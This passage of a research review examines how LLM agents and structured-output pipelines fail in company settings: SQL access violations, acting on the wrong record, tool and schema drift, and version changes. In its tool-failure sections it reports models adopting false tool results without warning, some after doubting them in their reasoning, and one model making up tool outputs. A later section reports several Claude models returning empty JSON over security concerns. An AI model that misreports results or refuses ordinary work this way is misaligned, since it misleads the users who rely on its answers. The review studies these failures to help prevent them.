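| Cost | The query reads far more data than it needs | Scanning all the main tables with no date limit |

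The benchmark has 100 reporting questions about invented car-dealer data. The right response to 82 of them is a query. The model should decline the other 18 or ask for clarification, for instance because the company has no approved definition of customer lifetime value.

Sasidharan Pillai compared four systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8. The schema-only system received the raw table definitions. A retrieval system received descriptions of tables and columns that matched keywords in the question. A definitions-only system received the approved measures and the categories for breaking them down. GROUND added the approved joins, a glossary, the user's access rule and the checks.

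| Measure | Schema only | Retrieval | Definitions only | GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that ran | 95.1% | 64.6% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Result matched exactly | 0% | 0% | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| Values matched, ignoring layout | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 95.1% |
| Questions with any scored error | 79% | 54% | 40% | 0% |
| Schema errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Metric errors | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Join errors | 12% | 7% | 5% | 0% |
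| Grain errors | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter errors | 78% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Security errors | 78% | 53% | 35% | 0% |
| Correct refusals or clarifications | 88.9% | 72.2% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Average tokens per question | 2,140 | 1,574 | 6,102 | 10,714 |
| Average time per question | 6.1 s | 5.0 s | 6.2 s | 7.8 s |

The zero accuracy scores in the first two columns mostly reflect missing information. When the manager of the West region asked for last month's service revenue, the schema-only query left out four required conditions, such as counting only closed repair orders. The model had no way to learn of those conditions. In both systems, practically every query that ran seems to have had a filter error. The schema-only system produced 78 queries that ran and had filter errors on 78 questions, and the retrieval system had 53 of each. The retrieval system's lower error rates therefore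 don't show that its queries were better.

The main finding is that approved definitions eliminated metric, grain and filter errors, but 35% of questions still produced queries that violated row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each user may see. A definition of revenue doesn't specify who may see the revenue data, so access needed an explicit policy, and GROUND checked every query against that policy.

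However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of stating the access rule from the effect of checking it, because only GROUND received the rule and it also had the checks. Only nine of the 82 queries needed revision, so the model mostly complied on its first attempt once it had the rule. The checks matter for the remaining cases, since a company can't accept even an occasional leak between regions. GROUND's retry loop also uses the same checks as the scoring, so its zeros are partly a product of the design. Many databases can apply row-level rules themselves, whatever query the model writes, and that protection doesn't depend on reading the query's text correctly.

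Sasidharan Pillai repeated the comparison on 271,718 real complaints to the US vehicle-safety regulator, using 40 questions and hand-written reference queries. GROUND returned the right values every time and never broke the access rules. The other three systems were right 62–68% of the time and broke the access rules in 25–33% of their answers. These rules, which limited each analyst to one manufacturer, were added for the test.

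On a harder set of 40 questions, GROUND had no filter or access violations across four models, but its checks did not prevent other errors. With GROUND, Llama-3.3-70B returned the right values only 25% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler systems. In all three runs, Opus 4.8 invented a formula for "year-over-year change", a measure with no approved definition.

### Acting on the wrong customer

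When a model operates software, it must choose both the right tool and the right record. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave five models 60 tasks such as "email Alex about the launch", when the company might have several people called Alex. None of the methods chose the wrong tool, but the ordinary ones acted on the wrong person, document or account in 24–26% of runs. Requiring the system to identify the record before acting removed these errors, but the system completed fewer tasks because it stopped to ask more often.

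Their follow-up, *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), looks at longer tasks. In one example, a user asks an agent to find the Northwind Global account, add a call note, update the renewal date and email the account's owner. The database also contains a similar account, Northwind Labs. After the first step, the instructions refer to the account only as "it" or "that account". Binding drift occurs when the agent starts with Northwind Global but later acts on Northwind Labs. Error propagation occurs when the agent starts with Northwind Labs and carries the mistake forward, so it emails Sam, who owns the Labs account, instead of Dana, who owns the Global account.

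Let bₖ be the record the agent uses at its k-th scored action, and eₖ the correct one. For each workflow:

- drift = 1 if b₁ = e₁ and bₖ ≠ eₖ at some later action
- propagation = 1 if b₁ ≠ e₁ and at least two actions use the wrong record

A workflow can't count towards both. Steps where the agent asks a question or picks the wrong tool don't count as wrong-record actions.

The benchmark has 200 workflows of three to five steps, with 40 for each of five patterns that might cause confusion. The last two columns give the number of wrong actions across eight models, with no safeguard and with an entity lock. An entity lock is software that reuses the first record at every step.

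| Pattern | Source of confusion | No safeguard | Entity lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal recurrence | Several meetings are called "Weekly Sync", and later steps say only "that meeting" | 194 | 383 |
| Distractor injection | A record with the same name and more prominent details appears midway | 245 | 722 |
| Dependent chain | A later step concerns a related record, such as the account's owner | 61 | 1,011 |
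| True ambiguity | Nothing identifies the right record, so the agent should ask | 571 | 565 |
| Silent switch | Three records share a name, and the detail that separates them is not repeated | 407 | 630 |

For every pattern except true ambiguity, these counts come from an experiment in which the researchers planted an early mistake. Before the first step, they inserted a false note into the agent's history, naming the wrong record as the one it had already identified. When they left the history alone, agents drifted in 18% of the workflows they had started correctly. In workflows with at least three scored actions, the share of actions on the wrong record rose from 3% in the first two to 28% in the third. But that group's 128 runs apparently cover only 16 different workflows, each run on eight models.

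The lock eliminated drift, but it made planted mistakes much worse because it repeated them unchanged. The researchers compared the lock with a second model call that reread the user's original request and chose the record from scratch.

| Safeguard after a planted mistake | Wrong actions | Unnecessary questions | Fully correct workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Entity lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
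| Second check by the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Second check by a small, cheap model | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| Check against the known answer | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

With the small model, wrong actions fell by 79%, but the agent asked many more questions, so slightly fewer workflows were fully correct. The paper concedes that asking may be reasonable when the request and the history conflict. For Claude Opus 4.5, the lock raised wrong actions from 52 to 442.

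A lock predictably repeats a planted error, so the useful results are the size of the effect and the differences between patterns. The agent's instructions told it not to "silently switch" records, which may have discouraged it from correcting the planted one. Whether a company should use a lock depends on which mistake is more common. A lock suits a workflow whose first step uses a reliable account number, but it is risky when the agent has to guess from a name.

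### One wrong argument in a valid call

A single call can also go wrong when its arguments have the right names and types but one value is incorrect. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured the damage by replacing one argument in an agent's first tool call with another value that fitted the schema, such as changing London to Manchester or using another patient's identifier. Gurram made the change after the model had written the call, so the experiment measures how errors spread, not how often models make them.

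The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same arguments (apart from a shared calendar), so ordinary code could compute what the correct call would have returned. The scoring program checked which tools ran, their arguments, any resulting change to stored data, and whether the values in the final answer came from the correct results.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate was 52.4% without the altered argument and 74.5% with it. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This comparison is less clean because Gurram selected the pairs by what happened after the alteration. Across all pairs, 286 tasks went from right to wrong, and in 157 of them the main fault was that the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

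Other ways of scoring missed most of this. A panel of three language models found an increase in errors of only 2.5 points, and a simple text match found a decrease of 3.2 points. Both compared the answers with reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which name a task but contain no temperature. The text match also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4% on ordinary tasks, while the deterministic checks gave it 5.6%. The model had run no tool in 94% of those tasks, and it often made up the result.

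The increases in error may not carry over to current systems, because the models are old and the setup hid the tools' parameter schemas. When Gurram supplied the schemas, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The scoring method has stronger support. It disagreed with the majority of three human annotators in 18 cases. The recomputed results supported the scoring program in 16 of these and the annotators in none, and two were unclear. The annotators had seen only the same vague reference texts.

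### Whether agents notice a wrong result

An agent could limit the damage by noticing that a result looks wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks and introduced one fault per run. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as one for a timeout or a renamed parameter. Others altered a successful result, for instance by changing a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list.

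Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. If they flagged undetected wrong values by chance at the same rate, they detected only about 44% of wrong values. Versions of the models that reason before answering noticed faults less often than the ordinary versions, by an average of 9.3 points.

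*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also found that whether a failed call returned an error signal accounted for almost all the variation in the agents' responses. A lookup that reports success but returns an empty balance is therefore more dangerous than one that times out.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, replaced correct tool results with believable false ones and measured how often 14 models carried the false content into their final answers. The models did so in 68.0% of web-search cases, 40.1% of cases where another model supplied a summary, and 35.5% of calculations. Even on calculations they could do correctly without a tool, they adopted the false result 33.5% of the time. Some models questioned the result in their written reasoning, or stated the correct value there, and then gave the user the false one without a warning.

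Telling models to check their results helped in one of the two studies but not in the other. When Kraishan added an instruction to check each result, detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, instructions to verify results reduced adoption for all three tools. The difference may arise because Kraishan's agents had to spot the fault in the middle of a longer plan. Kraishan also tested only two versions of one model, with a single wording of the instruction.

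Errors in company data are harder for a model to detect than errors in general knowledge. A model may know the capital of France, but it has no independent knowledge of a customer's balance, so it can only look for inconsistencies. *When Tools Fail* (2026) includes faults that can be detected this way, such as a count of ten beside a list of two items, or data about a different city from the one requested. Ordinary code can catch both by comparing the count with the list and the returned city with the requested one, but a wrong balance for the right customer may not be inconsistent with anything else in the data.

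### How far synthetic tasks represent company systems

Almost all these experiments use invented data, simulated tools or planted faults. This makes causes easier to identify, because the researcher knows the right answer and can change one thing at a time, but the results are much weaker evidence of how often the failures occur at work. In the GROUND experiments, the schema-only system used the same model in both tests but got 0% of values right on the invented dealer data and 65% on the real complaints. The score depended heavily on how many unstated business rules the test contained.

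Schema size also matters. The database in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* has eight tables, whereas a company's data warehouse may have hundreds, several of which could plausibly contain "orders". Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a comparison in which o1-preview, a model from 2024, scored 91.2% on an academic benchmark and 21.3% on one with large company-style schemas. Current models are much stronger, but the gap shows that a score on small schemas can be a poor guide to performance on large ones.

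Small tests can also give misleading scores. In *ESQ-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 95.8% on one group of questions in a pilot, but 57.2% after the whole set grew from 142 questions to 550. Answer keys need checking too, because 38% of the stored tool-call sequences in Gurram's benchmark contradicted the question the agent received.

Some newer benchmarks are built from company material. *EntSQL* (2026) uses real operational data with private business rules and reporting conventions. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) uses 5,176 queries that ran in a company's own systems, although a model wrote the matching questions. Those questions may follow the wording of the query more closely than an employee's would, which could make them easier to answer.

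The gap is wider for multi-step tasks. Suresh Babu and Indukuri note that real workflows can take 15–50 steps and involve untidy records that change while the agent works. They say their 18% drift rate describes how agents behave under deliberate pressure, not how often deployed agents switch customers.

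## How output structure fails and changes between prompts and model versions

Code can easily reject a record with the wrong structure, but the error message often leaves out part of the problem. A pipeline that has worked for months can also start failing after the prompt or model changes.

### Kinds of structural failure

For *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, the independent researcher Amit Verma collected 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and classified the failures. Each prompt stated the schema and asked for JSON only, and nothing else forced the models to comply. The questions came from two public collections, one based on Wikipedia and one on company financial reports. For each question, the model listed the people, places or organisations involved, gathered facts about them and wrote an answer, with a separate schema for each step. Every reply was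 checked with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. After a failure, the model received the error message and had up to three more attempts.

In all, 1,126 attempts failed, or 28.2%. A program gave each of them one category by applying these rules in order and stopping at the first match:

1. The reply begins with a code fence (three backtick characters).
2. At least 20 characters of ordinary text come before the JSON.
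3. The reply is a copy of the schema, recognisable by at least two schema keywords such as `properties` and `required` at the top level.
4. Otherwise, the category follows from the error that Pydantic reports. If there are several errors, the most frequent kind decides.

| Category | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Value or list outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
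| Identifier that breaks a required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The schema itself instead of a record | 38 | 3.4% |
| Text before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside a closed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other unreadable JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

Failures to match a required pattern are often understandable. One rule required identifiers to start with a lower-case letter, but a GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the name but starts with a digit. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but nothing in the task indicated that the model should add that prefix.

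To check the categories, Verma labelled 100 more failures by hand without seeing the program's answers, and agreed with it on only 69. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, the validator had reported a value as too long and Verma could not confirm it, so the low agreement mostly reflects how hard it is to count characters by eye. The larger limitation is that Verma wrote the schemas, and other schemas would produce a different mix of failures.

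*Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tested models on turning doctors' notes into JSON and also found that code fences were a very common error. The DeepSeek and Phi models added them consistently, while Mistral returned the right format every time.

### Faults behind the code fence

A line of code can remove a fence, but the contents may still be invalid. When Verma removed the fences from all 681 replies and validated the contents, only 48.0% passed. Of the 354 that still failed, 327 broke a length limit, 26 had an identifier that didn't match its required pattern, and one lacked a required field.

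Suppose the invoice schema limits the `notes` field to 250 characters, and the model returns a 280-character note in a record wrapped in a Markdown code fence. The parser stops at the first backtick and reports invalid JSON. The length error appears only after someone fixes the fence.

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how much this matters. It put a fence around all 475 of its first attempts, although the prompt forbade fences. By the third attempt the fences were gone, but in 24 cases the model used up its retries, and every one of those ended on a length fault. In all 24, the first attempt had already broken the same limit behind its fence. (A later section covers retries.)

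How often a fence hides other errors varies by model. Removing the fence made 37 of Claude Sonnet 5's 41 fenced replies valid, but only 290 of Haiku's 640. A company that counts each removed fence as a repaired record would be roughly right about Sonnet 5 but would report more than twice the true number for Haiku. These counts support Verma's recommendation to remove the fence, validate again and record any remaining errors.

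### Similar failure rates, different fixes

The overall failure rate is 28.2%, mostly because of Haiku, which produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without Haiku, the rate is 9.3%. Rates for individual models are more useful, but an engineer still can't tell from them what to change.

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common fault | Share of that model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier breaks its pattern | 66.7% |
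| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Value too long | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Returns the schema | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence | 61.2% |

Code that removes fences would cut Sonnet 5's failure rate to 9.6% and do nothing for the other three.

The schema's length limits caused 18 of Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures. Eight of the 18 were notes of 251 to 315 characters in a field that allowed 250. When Verma validated the same 178 stored attempts again under higher limits, all 18 passed, and total failures fell to 10. This is a reason to measure how long a model's values are before setting a limit, although a limit may exist for a good reason, such as the width of a database column.

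Pattern failures need more care because one pattern can contain two rules. The identifier pattern restricted the permitted characters and also capped the length at 31. When Verma allowed identifiers to begin with a digit, two GPT-5.6 models went from four failures of that kind to none, but from four over-long identifiers to ten. Those numbers are too small to show that the change made identifiers longer, but they do show that loosening the character rule does not fix length errors. With a separate length rule, the two failures would have appeared as different errors.

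The mix of faults also depends on the task. Sonnet 5 failed about as often on the financial questions (21.1%) as on the Wikipedia questions (21.6%), but fences caused 81.4% of its Wikipedia failures and only 25.0% of its financial failures. Length was the most common fault on the financial questions.

### What changes when the model changes

The best-known measurement of output drift is now mostly of historical interest. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and asked for code only. They submitted each reply unedited to an online judge, and the share that ran and passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version.

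The June version wrote better code, but it had started putting code fences around its programs, which would have broken software that ran its replies directly. With the extra text removed, the share of its programs that worked rose to 70%, while the March version's stayed at 52%.

In another of their tests, results improved with the June version of GPT-4. The test used an application built with LangChain, a popular framework for language-model software, which required replies in a fixed format: an action followed by text. The March version often broke this format, so the application reported an error even when the model had found the right answer. Exact matches with the reference answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June.

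Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side. The fall from 52% to 10% shows how an upgrade can affect a strict parser, but it is not evidence that a dated version changed. Later writers sometimes wrongly cite the study as proof that models change silently. For example, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes the fall as happening without a version change.

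Newer models still differ in format from the ones they replace. In Verma's data, Sonnet 4.6 produced no fenced replies in 502 attempts, but its successor Sonnet 5 produced 41 in 313. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Sonnet 4.6 ran at temperature zero and Sonnet 5 at its default setting. Still, a company with a strict parser that switched from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 could have encountered this failure for the first time. GPT-4o's most common failure, returning the schema, did not appear in any GPT-5.6 model.

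Chishti and colleagues looked for such changes across seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts for login functions, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times by hand through the chat website. Login and database functions stayed fairly stable, while JSON tasks changed more:

- Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra object of metadata.
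- Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON, citing security concerns, for a prompt with missing data that Haiku 3.5 had filled in.
- Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python.

The empty JSON may have been the better answer if the data was missing, but a program that expected a full record would fail on it.

This study is small and gives no failure rates. The chat website also hides exact version numbers and settings. The researchers suspect a silent change because a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. But they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so chance explains the result equally well.

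### Items that get worse when the average improves

An upgrade can raise average accuracy and still break records that used to be right. Suppose the old model extracts 900 of 1,000 test invoices correctly and the new one 930. The new model may have fixed 70 of the old errors and broken 40 records that were correct. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the established term "negative flip" for an item that goes from right to wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such items among those the old model got right:

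P(new model wrong | old model right)

In the invoice example it is 40/900, or 4.4%. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect on a medical exam, where GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points between March and June but 12.2% of its answers changed.

A person could check the items at risk if they were known in advance. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signals for identifying them on six updates of open-weight models (models with downloadable weights) of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signals included the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 points.

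No signal worked best on every task. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. Comparisons between the two models helped more often on harder maths and code, though the best signal there still varied with the update. Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a random negative flip above a random other item, so 0.5 is chance. On one large multiple-choice test, confidence scored 0.82–0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly, but only 0.59–0.63 on the full set. A company processing new invoices can't limit the check to those the old model would have got right, because it doesn't know which ones they are.

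They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old model. The old model got some items wrong that the new one had right, so only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. They chose the signals after seeing the results, which makes the method look better than it is.

None of these tasks involved filling in records, and the models were small. Computing the signals also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which commercial providers mostly don't offer. For most companies, the practical way to find negative flips is to keep a set of documents with known answers and run the old and new models on it.

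### Prompt edits that help one task and harm another

A company can cause the same kind of drift itself by editing a prompt. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested five prompts on two small open-weight models, with 30 cases per task. The tasks included extracting data as strict JSON and answering questions from supplied passages with citations. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

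| Model and task | Basic prompt | Generic rules added to the task | Full "improved" system prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |

For Qwen 2.5, the same added rules raised extraction from 4 to 22 and cut cited answers from 26 to 9. Those changes are too large to attribute to chance, but Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could be due to chance, and each case ran only once. The large gains in extraction are also due in large part to a weak starting point, because the basic prompt often produced code fences or explanations that broke the strict JSON rule. The checks on cited answers tested for citation marks and expected words, so a lower score doesn't always mean that more answers were false.

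The results show why a team that shares one set of instructions across several tasks needs to test every task after each edit, including those it did not mean to change. Today's large models may react differently to the edits tested.

Hidden faults can also make a prompt test misleading. Verma gave Haiku a prompt with examples of correct and incorrect formatting. The share of attempts with a fence was 25.0%, against 49.0% with the original prompt, while the share in the length category was 22.7%, against 14.4%. When the length faults hidden behind fences are included, the share is 36.9% with the new prompt and 37.8% with the original, so there is no sign that the new prompt made the output longer. The two groups of runs differed in size and date, so the comparison doesn't show which prompt is better.

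### Pinning the model version

The first defence is to pin the version by calling a model by a dated name, which should always lead to the same model, whereas an undated name can later lead to a newer one. Verma's study covered nine models but requested only Haiku 4.5 by a dated name. Replies from the two GPT-4o models included a dated version, but replies from the other six gave only the undated name, so later calls to those six names might not reproduce the results.

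Pinning relies on the provider to keep the model the same, and outsiders have tested whether providers do. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, watched 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from ten providers for over four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly from call to call, so the researchers averaged them over 24 calls and compared each window with the next:

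S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two windows. They reported a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models served by hosting companies. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change to how text is split into tokens. No provider confirmed a specific change, but Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and a shift in probabilities need not alter any invoice record.

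The lack of changes at OpenAI is some evidence that its pinned versions, including `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, were stable in 2025. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect present in all eight runs with that version in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight in June, and attributes this to a silent update. This is a single case, and a fault in the experiment could also produce a zero in every run.

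Faults in a provider's systems can also affect the output customers receive. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4 with no change to the interface. One bug misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into the output. A company that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't depend on a provider, but Commey notes that updates to the local software can also alter the output.

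Pinning a model version works only until that version is retired. *AI Assurance* (2026) puts the life of a version at 12 to 18 months, and *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), from a company with over a dozen products that use language models, describes having to change models about once a year. Few software projects seem to test when they switch. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined code changes in open-source applications that switched models. Only 4.5% of the descriptions of these changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (a set of tests for things that used to work), and 11% of the changes added testing code. Some projects may have tested without recording it, and companies may be more careful than volunteers.

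### A fixed test set and a contract for each task

The next step is to build a fixed set of documents with known correct records and rerun it after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including the core tasks and every previous failure, and running the set automatically when the model, prompt, search component or underlying documents change. The comparison should check for broken requirements rather than identical text, since two correct records can differ in wording. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run each time.

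An average over the whole test set can hide a regression, and a single failed item may be chance. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to track groups of similar cases on which a model should perform equally well. For invoices, the groups might be scans, invoices with no due date, and invoices in a foreign currency.

Each task then needs a contract, a written list of requirements with a pass mark for each. In an example from Chishti and colleagues, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format all its JSON correctly and produce no security violations. If a new model misses any of these, the release stops until someone reviews it. An invoice contract might require that every record match the schema and that the model almost never fill in a due date when the invoice has none.

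The pass marks are the weak point. Chishti and colleagues set theirs by intuition and list better methods as an open problem. A perfect score on a small test set is weak evidence of reliability, since a model that breaks the format in 9.5% of cases still has a 5% chance (0.905³⁰) of passing all 30 cases in a set of independent cases. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 cases with no failures.

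The evidence for this kind of testing comes mainly from company experience. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moves to a new model:

1. Run a set of migration tests on the new model to find the tasks that fail.
2. Update the prompts for those tasks.
3. Use a guide to the new model's prompting style while doing so.
4. Repeat until every migration test passes.
5. Run the regression tests on the current workload, and add any new failures to the migration tests.

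Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the company says this procedure reduced the work to a couple of weeks. It had no comparison group, and a team would probably be faster the second time anyway. Updating the prompts is an important part of the procedure, since a new model may do badly only because the company wrote the prompt for the old one.

### A trial on live documents

A fixed test set can't contain every layout that suppliers will send, so *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes two trials between the offline tests and full release. In shadow mode, the new model receives copies of live requests, and the company records its output without using it. In a canary release, the new model handles a small share of live requests while the old one handles the rest. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* suggests a share of about 10%, with an automatic return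 to the old model if the results get worse.

These are mostly recommendations. Among these sources, only *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment, which tested upgrades to embodied agents, AI systems that act through a body such as a robot's. Of the problems found before release, isolated tests caught 60% and shadow mode caught the other 40%. Some faults, such as unstable retries, appeared only under live timing. The result supports shadow trials in general, but the proportions may be quite different for invoices.

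A small trial also takes time to reveal rare faults. If a company processes 1,000 invoices a day and sends 100 of them to the new model, a fault that affects one invoice in 500 will turn up about once every five days. The trial will reveal broken structure immediately, but it will reveal wrong values only if someone checks a sample against the documents. Shadow mode is safer for payments, because nobody pays a supplier based on an untested record.

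### Watching null rates and field lengths

After release, a company can track statistics on each field, such as how often it is null. Suppose 30% of invoices normally have no due date. With 1,000 invoices a day, chance alone will usually move the daily null rate by less than three points. A sudden fall to 12% suggests that the model has started to invent dates, and a rise to 60% suggests that it is missing dates or that a field has a new name. The cause may also be harmless, such as a new supplier that always prints a due date, so someone should check the documents when the rate shifts sharply.

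Lengths can give an earlier warning. If notes limited to 250 characters grow from a typical length of 180 to 230, they still pass, but many will soon fail. Verma advises measuring lengths before setting limits, which uses the same kind of data, but did not test length as a continuing alarm. Counting how often the software removes a fence or repairs a field name is also useful, because repairs can hide gradual drift. The system in *Springdrift* avoids such repairs by checking XML, another text format, against a fixed schema and asking the model again if the check fails.

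None of these studies measured how many bad records an alarm on null rates or field lengths would catch. Chauvin and colleagues' comparison of log probabilities has the best experimental support. They made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, and their test distinguished altered models from the originals better than repeating 100 algebra questions did (it scored 0.915 against 0.878, where guessing would score 0.5). At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the questions. However, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities.

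A log-probability alarm shows that something about the model has changed, but the company still has to rerun its test set to find out whether its records are affected. Field statistics measure the records more directly but can miss errors that cancel out. If a model starts inventing due dates for 50 invoices a day and overlooking the printed date on 50 others, the null rate stays at 30%.

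## When the tools and schemas around a model change

Tool calls can fail even when a company pins its model version, because other teams and suppliers keep changing the tools the model uses. This interface drift can start with a renamed field, a new default or an added tool that resembles an old one.

### The three parts of an interface

A model knows a tool only through the text that the surrounding software puts in front of it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write the three parts of this interface as I = (d, s, C), for the description, the argument schema and the list of available tools. Any of the three can change while the tool does the same job as before. Suppose a company has a tool called `pay_invoice`:

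| Part | Example of a change | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Someone adds an example that uses the old field name `total` | The model copies the old name |
| Argument schema | `total` becomes `amount_total` | The model still sends `total` |
| List of tools | The company adds `schedule_payment`, which also mentions paying invoices | The model picks the wrong tool |

Some agents save successful tool calls for reuse, but renaming a field makes those saved calls invalid. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), few systems track which version of a tool a saved call belongs to.

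Many tools now connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server publishes each tool's name, description and argument schema. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

A language model then made similar changes to 123 servers, and 12 models attempted the same 201 tasks before and after. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect. Some of these edits changed what the tools could do as well as how they looked, so the drops don't measure confusion about the interface alone.

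### Repairing a failed call

Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the tools' functions fixed, changed only the interface, and tested whether ordinary code and one or two extra model calls could correct the resulting errors without retraining. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. They used 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, in which the model must infer a tool call from a group conversation, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which has single requests for a wide range of tools. The changes included outdated examples, renamed fields and extra tools with overlapping descriptions (one per DICE-BENCH task and three per BFCL task).

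Their repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, has three steps:

1. **Validation.** Code checks the tool name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. A valid call goes ahead unchanged, and an invalid one produces a list of errors.
2. **Retry for a missing tool name.** If the call names no tool, the model sees the available tools again and must produce a complete call.
3. **One repair.** If the call still has errors, the model receives the conversation, the failed call, the error list and a short card showing the tool's current fields and types. Where the provider allows it, the software also forces the model to use the tool it has already chosen.

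For example, if the model sends `total` to the changed `pay_invoice` tool, the error list shows that `amount_total` is missing, and the repair can supply it.

With the changed interfaces, SchemaShield-Lite raised accuracy from 0.717 to 0.813 on DICE-BENCH and from 0.580 to 0.805 on BFCL. A separate set of runs compared it with simpler retries:

| Method | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 0.713 | 0.590 |
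| Same prompt again | 0.727 | 0.610 |
| Notice that the call was invalid, with a list of tool names | 0.753 | 0.625 |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 0.813 | 0.795 |

The plain retry is a weak comparison because at temperature zero the same prompt will usually produce much the same call. The third row is a fairer comparison, and its scores are still far below those of the full method. The retry for missing tool names also mattered, since an earlier version without it reached only 0.780 on DICE-BENCH and 0.725 on BFCL.

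Most of the gain was recovery from drift. SchemaShield-Lite fixed 19 of the 22 DICE-BENCH calls that had been right before the change and wrong after it, and 33 of 45 on BFCL. It also fixed 10 calls on DICE-BENCH and 12 on BFCL that the model had got wrong with the original interface. It broke no correct calls, which its design almost guarantees because it leaves valid calls alone.

That design also lets through calls that are valid but wrong. After the change, 85 DICE-BENCH calls were wrong and 22 of them passed validation, though only two of those 22 had been right with the original interface.

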